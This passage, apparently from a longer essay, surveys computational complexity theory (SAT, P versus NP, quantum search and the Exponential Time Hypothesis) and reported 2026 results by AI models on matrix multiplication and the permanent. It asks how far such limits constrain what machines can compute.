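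A bottleneck alone doesn't establish Dettmers's broader conclusion. He has argued in a forum comment that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, because silicon that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. He may well be right about density, but a machine that fills a hall doesn't need to be as dense as a brain. It needs enough chips, enough power and a way to divide the work, and the time and energy spent moving data determine how expensive that is.

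Dettmers's own recent work also shows how much can change without better chips. Dettmers (2026) describes leaving research on efficient hardware use in 2024, partly because of diminishing returns, to work on coding agents. He started with a small open model that solved almost none of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model kept misspelling function names when looking them up. Matching each misspelt name to the closest real one raised its score to 7%, and repairing unfinished commands raised it to 14%. Similar fixes raised it to 24%, at a time when GPT-4o, which was much more expensive to build, scored 25%.

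## What complexity theory means by a hard problem

A better method can get more out of the same chips, as Dettmers's repairs to his coding agent did. Complexity theorists study the limits of such improvements. Their results apply to every possible program for a problem, including those nobody has written yet.

### Satisfiability, P and NP

Their standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. A small one is

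(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Each bracketed group is a clause, and every clause must be true. Three variables allow 2^3 = 8 assignments, and two of them work: A and C true with B false, or B true with A and C false. Adding the clauses (not A or B) and (A or not B) leaves no assignment that works.

A solver doesn't have to try all eight. If A is true, the second clause forces C to be true, and the third then forces B to be false. When every clause has two parts, each guess forces a chain of other values in this way. If the chain produces no contradiction, the solver can keep the guess. If it does, the solver tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. The solver never has to go back to an earlier guess, so the work grows polynomially. This version, 2-SAT, therefore belongs to P, the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves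 in polynomial time on every instance.

In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts. If one part is false, either of the other two could still make the clause true, so guessing one variable's value often doesn't determine any others, and a wrong guess may not be detected until many guesses later. Nobody has found a method that always solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.

A proposed solution to 3-SAT is easy to check with one pass through the clauses. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and the class contains all of P. A "no" may be harder to prove, since no known method gives a short proof for every formula that has no solution.

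In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time, and Leonid Levin found a similar result independently. Suppose a mapmaker wants to colour fifty countries red, green or blue so that no neighbours match. The translation uses 150 variables, such as "France is red". One clause for each country requires it to have a colour, and three clauses for each border rule out a match. A fast algorithm for SAT could therefore be used to solve the map problem quickly too.

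A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, as is the problem of deciding whether a round trip through every city on a map can be shorter than a given length. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

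If P and NP differ, then for any algorithm that always answers SAT correctly, and for any polynomial, there are formulas on which the algorithm takes more steps than the polynomial allows. This result applies to a single algorithm that has to handle every formula. An algorithm could still solve nearly all formulas quickly, or all the formulas anybody wants to solve. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that known heuristics solve some 3-SAT instances quickly but that others easily defeat them.

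The statement also concerns exact answers, and approximate ones can be easier to find. If a coin toss sets each variable, a clause with three different variables fails only when all three parts are false, which happens one time in eight. Random guessing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

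Finally, it concerns how running time grows as the number of variables increases without limit. It gives no size at which formulas become difficult, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast up to a million variables and slow only beyond that.

### Generalised chess and the halting problem

A winning position in chess has no short proof of the kind that SAT has, because a complete strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on n × n boards, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. They proved that deciding who can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case.

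This result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Theorists had already proved that some problems with exponential-time algorithms have no polynomial-time ones, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to translate every problem with an exponential-time algorithm into chess positions. But their theorem is about perfect play from arbitrary positions on boards of every size. Ordinary chess has one board size and a finite number of positions, so the theorem puts no limit on it. A program also doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human player.

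Hardness results seldom give the amount of computation needed for inputs of one fixed size. Aaronson cites an exception, in which Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer described a simple problem in logic and proved that any circuit solving it for instances of size 610 needs at least 10^125 gates. That is a hundred thousand times the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe. The bound applies to circuits that handle every instance of that size, so a particular instance may still be easy.

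Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Suppose a program, H, could always do this. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. If the programmer runs D on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

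Giving H more time doesn't help, because the proof doesn't limit how long H can run. The proof does assume that programs can use unlimited memory. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^b steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A long enough simulation would therefore show whether a program on any real machine halts, but with only 1,000 bits of memory, it could take about 10^301 steps. People have no known method for the general case either.

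### Exhaustive search on physical budgets

The physical limits on computation let us calculate how far exhaustive search could ever get. A SAT formula with n variables has 2^n candidate assignments. The table gives the largest n for which a solver could try them all in a year if checking each one took a single operation. For example, a machine that does 10^18 operations a second does 3.2 × 10^25 in a year, and log2 of that is 84.7.

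The Sun gives off about 3.83 × 10^26 watts. At 300 kelvins, where erasing a bit takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, that would be enough for 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. The table is based on one erasure per candidate. The last row covers the universe's whole history instead of a year.

| Budget | Operations | Largest n, trying all 2^n | Largest n for 3-SAT at 1.307^n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
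| Person, one a second | 3.2 × 10^7 | 25 | 64 |
| Machine, 10^18 a second | 3.2 × 10^25 | 85 | 219 |
| Sun's whole output at Landauer's limit | 4.2 × 10^54 | 181 | 470 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 | 501 |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 399 | 1,032 |

These figures are rounded to the nearest whole number, so the person would actually need 388 days for n = 25. Checking a real candidate takes more than one operation, but even a thousand operations per candidate would lower the figures for exhaustive search by only 10.

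With exhaustive search, a machine 10^18 times faster than a person can handle only 60 more variables in the same time. Özkural limits what blind search can learn by using the 10^120 operations the universe could have performed so far. If the shortest description of a pattern is longer than about 400 bits, or 50 typed characters, such a search is not guaranteed to have found it by now. He concludes that a learner has to build on what it already knows.

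The last column of the table shows the effect of a better method. Before 2026, the best known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n attempts. It builds on work by Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane. In each attempt, the program goes through the variables in random order. If it detects that the clauses force a variable's value, it sets that value, and otherwise it picks true or false at random. If the formula has a solution, each attempt has at least about a 1 in 1.307^n chance of finding it. Since 1.307^n is 2^(0.386n), this is equivalent to guessing only 39% of the variables.

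With this method, the 10^18 machine reaches 219 variables. Lloyd's computer is about 5 × 10^32 times faster but reaches only 193 by exhaustive search, so the better method helps more than the best hardware physics allows. This comparison counts each attempt as one operation, but the conclusion holds as long as an attempt takes fewer than about 78,000 operations on both machines.

With the better method, each doubling of speed adds 2.6 variables instead of one, so the machine's lead over the person grows from 60 variables to 155. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published algorithms whose running time grows even more slowly. However, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that their proved bounds beat the older methods only for formulas too large for anyone to write down.

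### Soap films and analogue machines

Perhaps a physical process could find the answer without going through the candidates. Aaronson's 2005 survey examines many such proposals, including one to use soap films to solve the Steiner tree problem. This NP-hard problem is to find the shortest network connecting n points on a plane, with extra junctions allowed. When two glass plates with pins between them are dipped in soapy water, a film forms between the pins and contracts into a short network.

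Bringsjord and Taylor based an argument on this in *P=NP*, which they posted in 2004. Placing the pins takes a number of steps proportional to n, and dipping the plates and lifting them out takes two more. They reasoned that an ordinary computer can simulate soap films with only a polynomial slowdown, so P must equal NP.

Aaronson used glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap to test whether a soap film would form the shortest network connecting three to seven pins. It usually did with three or four pins, but did worse with more. Dipping the same pins twice could give entirely different networks, and some left pins unconnected. Even with four or five pins, the film sometimes took about ten seconds to settle.

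This was a small kitchen experiment, but there is a general reason to expect the result. A film moves towards shorter networks and stops when every small change would make it longer, even if a much shorter network exists elsewhere. Aaronson compares it to a rock in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll up before it could roll further down. Proteins fold reliably into low-energy shapes probably because evolution selected the ones that do. An artificial protein designed to represent a hard 3-SAT formula would not have gone through that selection, so it might get stuck as the film does.

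Analogue computers store numbers as physical quantities, such as lengths or voltages. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time if it could add, subtract, multiply, divide or round down numbers of unlimited precision in a single step. Squaring a number roughly doubles how many digits it has, so n squarings produce a number with about 2^n digits. Multiplying numbers of that length in one step replaces exponentially many ordinary operations.

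No physical quantity has that many digits. Most physicists think that lengths below the Planck length, 1.62 × 10^-35 metres, have no meaning. A one-metre rod is 6 × 10^34 Planck lengths long, so its length can represent a number of at most 116 binary digits. A machine that starts from 3 and squares repeatedly exceeds 116 digits at the seventh squaring.

The same objection applies to an imagined machine that does its first step in one second, the next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running any program for those two seconds and checking whether it had halted. But Aaronson calculates that the machine's steps would shrink to the shortest meaningful time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, in fewer than 150 steps.

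Because of relativity, a traveller could leave a computer running on Earth, fly at nearly the speed of light, and come home after a short trip to find that the computer had worked for centuries. But the traveller's total energy grows in the same proportion as the time gained, so using this method for an exponentially long computation would take an exponential amount of energy.

Sending information into the past would be a shortcut to solving hard problems, though nobody knows how to do it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a program that receives a candidate solution from its own future. If the candidate is valid, the program sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next candidate on the list. If a valid solution exists, the only consistent history is one in which the program receives a valid solution, so it has to check only one candidate.

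### Quantum computers and Grover's algorithm

Quantum computers are the most serious candidate, because they exist and physicists understand the theory behind them. An ordinary n-bit memory is in one of 2^n states. An n-bit quantum memory has an amplitude for each of those states, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding the memory in that state. A quantum computer can therefore check all the possible solutions in one operation, but reading the result gives only one of them. If the amplitudes are all equal, reading the memory is no better than guessing at random.

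A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitude of the right answer grow. Lov Grover found a way to do this in 1996. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is right. The algorithm gives every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N, and then repeats a round of two steps:

1. It runs the check and reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude.
2. It replaces every amplitude by twice the average minus that amplitude.

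With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The first step changes the right candidate's amplitude to −1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/2, so the average is 1/4. The second step changes the three wrong ones to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reading the memory after this single round gives the right answer with certainty.

When a quantum search has a large number of candidates, N, each early round adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the right candidate. The amplitude comes close to 1 after about 0.785 × √N rounds, and further rounds shrink it again. For a million candidates that is 785 rounds, while an ordinary search takes 500,000 checks on average. The number of rounds grows with √N because each round adds to the amplitude, and the probability of finding the right candidate is the square of its amplitude.

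No quantum algorithm that can only test candidates can do better. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this in 1994, before Grover found his algorithm. They considered an algorithm running on a list with no right answer. Each query can look at many items at once, with probabilities that add up to 1. Over T queries, the probabilities add up to T, so at least one of the N items receives a total of no more than T/N.

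Now suppose that this item becomes the right answer and the algorithm runs again. Each query can change the computer's state only in proportion to the amplitude on that item. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that later steps can't enlarge the difference. Over all T queries, the differences add up to at most about

√(T × T/N) = T/√N.

The algorithm can't detect the answer until this is a sizeable fraction of 1, so T has to be of the order of √N.

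If quantum mechanics were even slightly nonlinear, the proof would fail. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that an error-free computer could then solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson doubts that the method would survive errors, because a nonlinear step could enlarge small errors as well as small signals.

For exhaustive search, Grover's algorithm roughly doubles the n that a given number of operations can reach. A quantum computer doing 10^18 rounds a second would reach n = 170 in a year, where the ordinary machine reaches 85. At a million rounds a second, it would reach 90. Dividing the candidates among a hundred quantum computers makes the search only ten times faster, because the number of rounds each needs is proportional to the square root of its share. The algorithm also speeds up repeated random attempts, so the running time of the older 3-SAT method would fall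 from about 1.307^n to about 1.143^n.

This leaves open whether a quantum algorithm could exploit a formula's structure instead of just testing candidates. Peter Shor's algorithm does something like this for factoring. It reduces the problem to finding the period of a repeating sequence, and it runs in polynomial time. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed a quantum method for NP-complete problems. The method starts with a simple system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the system until its lowest-energy state represents the solution. It did well in simulations with up to 20 variables, but Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani then constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version provably takes exponential time.

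Quantum computers also don't expand the set of computable problems. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by tracking all its amplitudes, though this may take exponentially longer. The halting problem therefore remains unsolvable. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reach the same conclusion and see no evidence that quantum hardware alone would lead to superintelligence.

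### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The proof by Bennett and colleagues covers only the search for a marked item. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a much broader limit, which applies to every yes-or-no question about a string of bits. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that a proof announced in 2019 had a serious flaw and its authors retracted it. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) proved the conjecture. Turturean works at Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the proof.

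The theorem counts queries, meaning how often an algorithm looks at its input. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Turturean proved that a polynomial of degree d, with values between 0 and 1 and variance v, always has a bit whose influence is at least

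(v/d)^7.

Earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as d grew.

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) assigns a weight to every bit of each input to a polynomial. The weights are large enough that, if another input gives the polynomial a different value, the weights of the bits where the two inputs differ add up to at least the difference in value. For a polynomial of degree d, a total weight of the order of d^2 is enough. The new step in the proof shows that any function with such small weights must have an influential bit.

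An ordinary algorithm can use this to imitate the quantum one. It looks up the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the remaining bits hardly matter. To get within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs, it needs at most

(4T)^8 × ε^-14 × δ^-8

queries. For almost all inputs, the quantum advantage in queries is therefore at most polynomial.

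This simulation is useless in practice. With T = 10 and both error limits at 0.1, the formula gives 7 × 10^34 queries, not counting the work of finding the influential bits. Four days later, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) reduced the count to a multiple of T^6/(εδ)^2, where ε is the fraction of the problem's inputs on which the algorithm may be wrong and δ is the share of all strings that the problem covers.

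Large quantum advantages on yes-or-no questions therefore depend on rare inputs. Shor's method works because its input is guaranteed to repeat, and hardly any strings do. Only one in 10^298 1,000-bit strings repeats every ten bits. The theorem doesn't extend to problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Blanc and colleagues point out that Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found such a problem that, on random inputs, takes a quantum computer polynomially many queries and an ordinary one exponentially many. For NP-complete problems, decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for either kind of computer.

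## Limits that are proved and limits that are only conjectured

The third premise of the opening argument is that no cleverer method avoids the growth in the amount of computation that hard problems require. Researchers have failed for fifty years to find such a method for any NP-complete problem, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

In computer science, an upper bound on the number of operations a problem requires is a number that some known method achieves, and a lower bound is one that no method can beat. An upper bound can be proved by describing one method and counting its operations, but a proof of a lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

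Some lower bounds are easy to prove. Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing two at a time takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest has to be ruled out and each comparison rules out only one. Going through the list once takes exactly n − 1 comparisons, so the bound can't be improved. The proof covers only methods that compare pairs, and a method that looked at the digits would need a separate proof. Every lower bound depends on a model of computation, which specifies which operations are counted.

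Other gaps take decades to close. The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns on a map. Any method has to look at every road, so the running time is at least proportional to the number of roads. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method in November 2026 that matches this bound without using random choices. The previous best such method was very slightly slower. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas.

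For satisfiability, the gap between what is proved and what is conjectured is enormous. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in June 2026 that nobody could prove even that it has no quadratic algorithm, one whose running time grows as n^2. His *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a made-up test for cliques, groups of people in a network who are all friends with one another. The test writes the network as a table of 0s and 1s, computes the table's eigenvalues (numbers that engineers use to study vibrations, among other things) and compares certain pairs of them. If a pair differs by more than 1/k, the test reports a clique of k people. A proof that P differs from NP has to rule out this test, even though nobody thinks it works, along with infinitely many other procedures that may be just as strange and may never search for a clique at all.

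A reader of Fortnow's post objected that Turing's proof about the halting problem, which uses diagonalisation, is short even though it also rules out infinitely many algorithms. Another reader answered that no algorithm solves the halting problem in any amount of time, whereas algorithms for satisfiability exist and the question is whether any of them is fast.

Diagonalisation can't settle P versus NP by itself. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving all programs the same helper, which answers certain questions in a single step. They showed that P equals NP with some helpers but not with others. A proof that used only diagonalisation would rely on running programs and reversing their answers, so it would reach the same conclusion with every helper, and that conclusion would be wrong for some of them.

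Attempted proofs often fail because they assume something about how every algorithm must work. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) object that a journal article's claimed proof of P ≠ NP makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for satisfiability.

### P versus NP

On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*). He thinks P and NP differ, because if they were equal, some algorithm could always find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. He finds that impossible to believe but can't disprove it.

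Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, gives two more reasons to believe that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have tried to solve NP-complete problems quickly and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for one would solve them all, so if P = NP, researchers in many fields have missed the same shortcut. Gasarch finds the second reason more convincing. Events in 2026 support that ranking, because several conjectures that rested mainly on failed attempts turned out to be false.

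A proof that P = NP might still be useless in practice, because a polynomial algorithm can be far too slow to run. The proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without providing one.

If P = NP, an algorithm that Leonid Levin described in 1973 finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, and checks every solution they produce. If some fast program is 1,000 bits long, it gets about one step in 2^1000, so the whole search takes roughly 10^301 times as long as that program would alone. The search still runs in polynomial time because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the formula.

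Fortnow also points out the opposite possibility, that P ≠ NP but ordinary solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about. So an answer to P versus NP wouldn't by itself show what machines can do.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The argument that physical limits hold machines back on hard problems needs a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If 3-SAT with n variables took about 2^√n operations, it would not be in P, but a million-fold speed-up would still take a machine from 1,600 variables to 3,600. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which would rule out an algorithm that fast. It says that for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) operations in the worst case. If ETH is true, a better algorithm could lower the constant in the exponent, but not below δ.

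Hundreds of studies relied on this hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that AI models had refuted it. Their algorithms decide whether a formula has a solution, and even count the solutions, in about

2^(C × n × ln ln n / √(ln n))

operations, where C is a constant. The fraction (ln ln n) / √(ln n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any δ. It shrinks extremely slowly.

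*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. It has three on/off switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying does not give this total.

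The method adds a dial, T. It replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. Counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0 gives each rule a score for each setting. Multiplying the two scores for each setting and adding the results over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T. At T = 0 this is the count of 5. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts, with three good settings and one, which multiply to give 3. The algorithm computes this easy value and the slope at T = 1, which is −2, and follows the line back to T = 0.

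A real formula gives a curve of much higher degree instead of a line, so the algorithm needs many readings to reconstruct it. The algorithm also can't cut every link between the parts, so it keeps a few summaries of each part, such as how many of its switches are on, and goes through all the combinations of summary values. Smaller parts need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions requires more slopes, slopes of slopes and so on at each one. Most of the proof is about limiting all this work at once. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables along a network.

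Dias and Lima calculate that the size at which such a bound beats exhaustive search depends heavily on C. Formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable have a somewhat better bound, with exponent C × n / √(ln n).

| C | Variables needed, any formula | Variables needed, few clauses per variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10^32 | 55 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 10^3517 | 3 × 10^43 |

OpenAI gave no value for C, so Dias and Lima worked it out from the proof. For random formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, C is roughly 600,000. With that value, the guaranteed running time beats exhaustive search only when n, the number of variables, has more than 500 billion binary digits. The observable universe has far too few atoms to store a formula that large.

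Anthropic's algorithm does better, though not enough to be useful. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowered the size at which the algorithm's bound beats those of the best older methods from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, or 10^126. Improving the constants further won't solve the problem, because by Majdoddin's calculation no algorithm of the same general design can improve on older methods for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

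The solvers that engineers use work differently. They guess values, and when a guess leads to a contradiction, they derive a new clause that prevents the same mistake later. Fortnow expects no version of the new algorithms to ever beat these solvers. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody apart from himself and his friends would notice immediate consequences.

The refutation also doesn't improve the algorithms for many NP-complete problems. Fortnow notes that it gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, and the best general algorithms still take roughly 2^n operations for n cities. An instance can be translated into 3-SAT, but the formula has far more than n variables, which cancels the gain.

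### What survived the refutation

Most results that relied on the hypothesis need only a small correction. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out any algorithm that takes 2^(L^c) operations on formulas of length L, for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent, though smaller than n, eventually outgrows n^c for every such c.

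A conjecture about formulas can also limit algorithms for other problems, if formulas can be translated into those problems. One such problem is deciding whether a road network without crossings has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A computer can translate a formula of size s into such a network with about s^2 towns. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.4) operations on networks with n towns would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) operations, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis forbids. ETH rules out any running time that grows more slowly than 2^(δ√n) for every δ > 0. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49), so its limit is only slightly weaker.

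Some limits did disappear, including one on cluster editing, the task of adding or removing at most k links so that a network falls into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Researchers had conjectured that an algorithm could do this in a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential in k, but others then showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now provides one. This took more than the refutation of ETH, because someone first had to find a compact translation of the problem into 3-SAT.

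Anthropic disproved two conjectures about computationally easy problems in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about n^2 operations for a list of n numbers, and most experts thought no method could have a lower exponent. Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992. For a billion numbers this saves less than 2%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The other conjecture concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map when the distances are whole numbers. Anthropic lowered the exponent for this problem from 3 to 2.9995.

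Gasarch counted these two and ETH among four favourite assumptions about hardness. The fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. It implies that for several optimisation problems, the known approximation methods are the best possible unless P = NP. One correct guess out of four is a poor record for expert opinion, but the three false conjectures each specified a precise rate of growth and were wrong by small margins. P ≠ NP claims much less, so it would still hold after a far bigger improvement in algorithms.

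### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and most of the computation in training and running AI models is matrix multiplication. The school method takes n^3 multiplications for two n × n matrices, so a 2 × 2 pair takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on matrices divided into four blocks, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.81.

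Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent, and by August 2026 it was 2.371177. In October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) gives a simpler version of the proof that works over every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual.

OpenAI's proof didn't come with a practical method. The proof uses functions called spectral points, which assign a size to problems such as matrix multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains that a limit on every spectral point gives an upper bound on the exponent, even though nobody knows whether mathematicians have found all the spectral points. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the argument gives no matrix size at which the new bound becomes competitive. Maier (2026)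 reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Rafael Pass later found a constructive proof. The result still concerns how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, not the speed of real programs.

Three researchers then showed that this kind of argument can't get the exponent below 9/4, though a different technique might have. Earlier lower bounds on the problem itself were very weak. A product has n^2 entries, so the exponent is at least 2, and the best results had only raised the minimum number of multiplications to a small multiple of n^2.

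On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method has an exponent below 9/4. The proof assumes that a better method exists and uses it to compress networks that check whether a list contains repeats. Compressing them repeatedly would eventually make them smaller than another theorem allows, so the better method can't exist. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent.

The theorem covers arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as unknowns, combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and must produce the exact product. Maier adds that OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each matrix size n, of at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is half a billion, while the school method uses a trillion. At this size, the theorem therefore leaves room to reduce the school method's count by a factor of up to 2,000, though nobody knows how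 much of that reduction a practical program could achieve.

Gasarch points out that there is no such bound for Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers. A method that accepts some error, as AI training does, might also do better.

Many experts had also guessed wrongly about this problem, but in the other direction. They believed the true exponent was 2, which would mean that methods much faster than any known were still to be found. Gasarch was prepared to accept 9/4 if nobody improved on it for 35 days, but he had never considered that someone might prove it optimal.

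### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s computers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N × log N operations for N samples because it reuses intermediate sums across frequencies. OpenAI found a method whose number of operations grows only slightly faster than N × √(log N), and proved that no method can beat N × √(log N) by more than a constant factor.

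Both results are about linear circuits, in which each step takes two available values, multiplies each by a chosen weight and adds them (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). The faster circuit predicts many of the values with little computation and then corrects the errors. The lower bound rests on the observation that in a circuit with too few steps, the outputs could depend on the inputs only through short paths that join few inputs to few outputs, plus a correction built from a small number of shared sums. The Fourier transform can't be built from those two parts.

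For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If the new method had the same overhead per step as the old one, it would run between four and five times as fast. Root.cz lists mobile networks, radar and medical scanners among the technologies that might benefit, but adds that this depends on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware. OpenAI's earlier improvement, in October, had reduced the exponent on the logarithm only very slightly.

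### The permanent and the determinant

For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both combine n! products, each with one entry from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

The determinant is easy to compute because its minus signs ensure that adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change it. A computer can therefore turn most entries into zeros and multiply the few that remain, which takes about n^3 operations. The permanent has no such rule, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2^n operations. If rows stand for workers and columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job.

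In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such circuits can evaluate, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of those formulas, including the permanent. After decades of slow progress, Aaronson was excited in August 2026, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that an OpenAI model had proved a lower bound of about n^2 × log log n. Readers replied that the model had used classical techniques, and one found it hard to see how these could lead to a proof of Valiant's conjecture. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (October 2026) still lists superpolynomial lower bounds for the permanent only for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

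Anthropic proved the conjecture on 23 November, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Anthropic's lower bound is

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k × log n), so both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial. Three independently written checkers have confirmed Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz.

The bounds are still far below the number of operations the best known methods use. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound for n = 1,000 would be about 3 million operations, while the best methods take around 10^301. The bound would not exceed n^3, the operation count for the determinant, until n passed 134 million.

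The proofs cover circuits that add and multiply, over every field except those of characteristic 2, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus are the same. They also show that the permanent can't be written as the determinant of a matrix of polynomial size. But they don't show that P ≠ NP. A computer can examine the individual bits of a number, which an algebraic circuit can't do, so it might have a faster way to compute the permanents of whole-number matrices.

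Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. Deciding whether a simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. In the algebraic counterpart, a computer can try random numbers to decide quickly whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than zero.

### Forecasts of a proof

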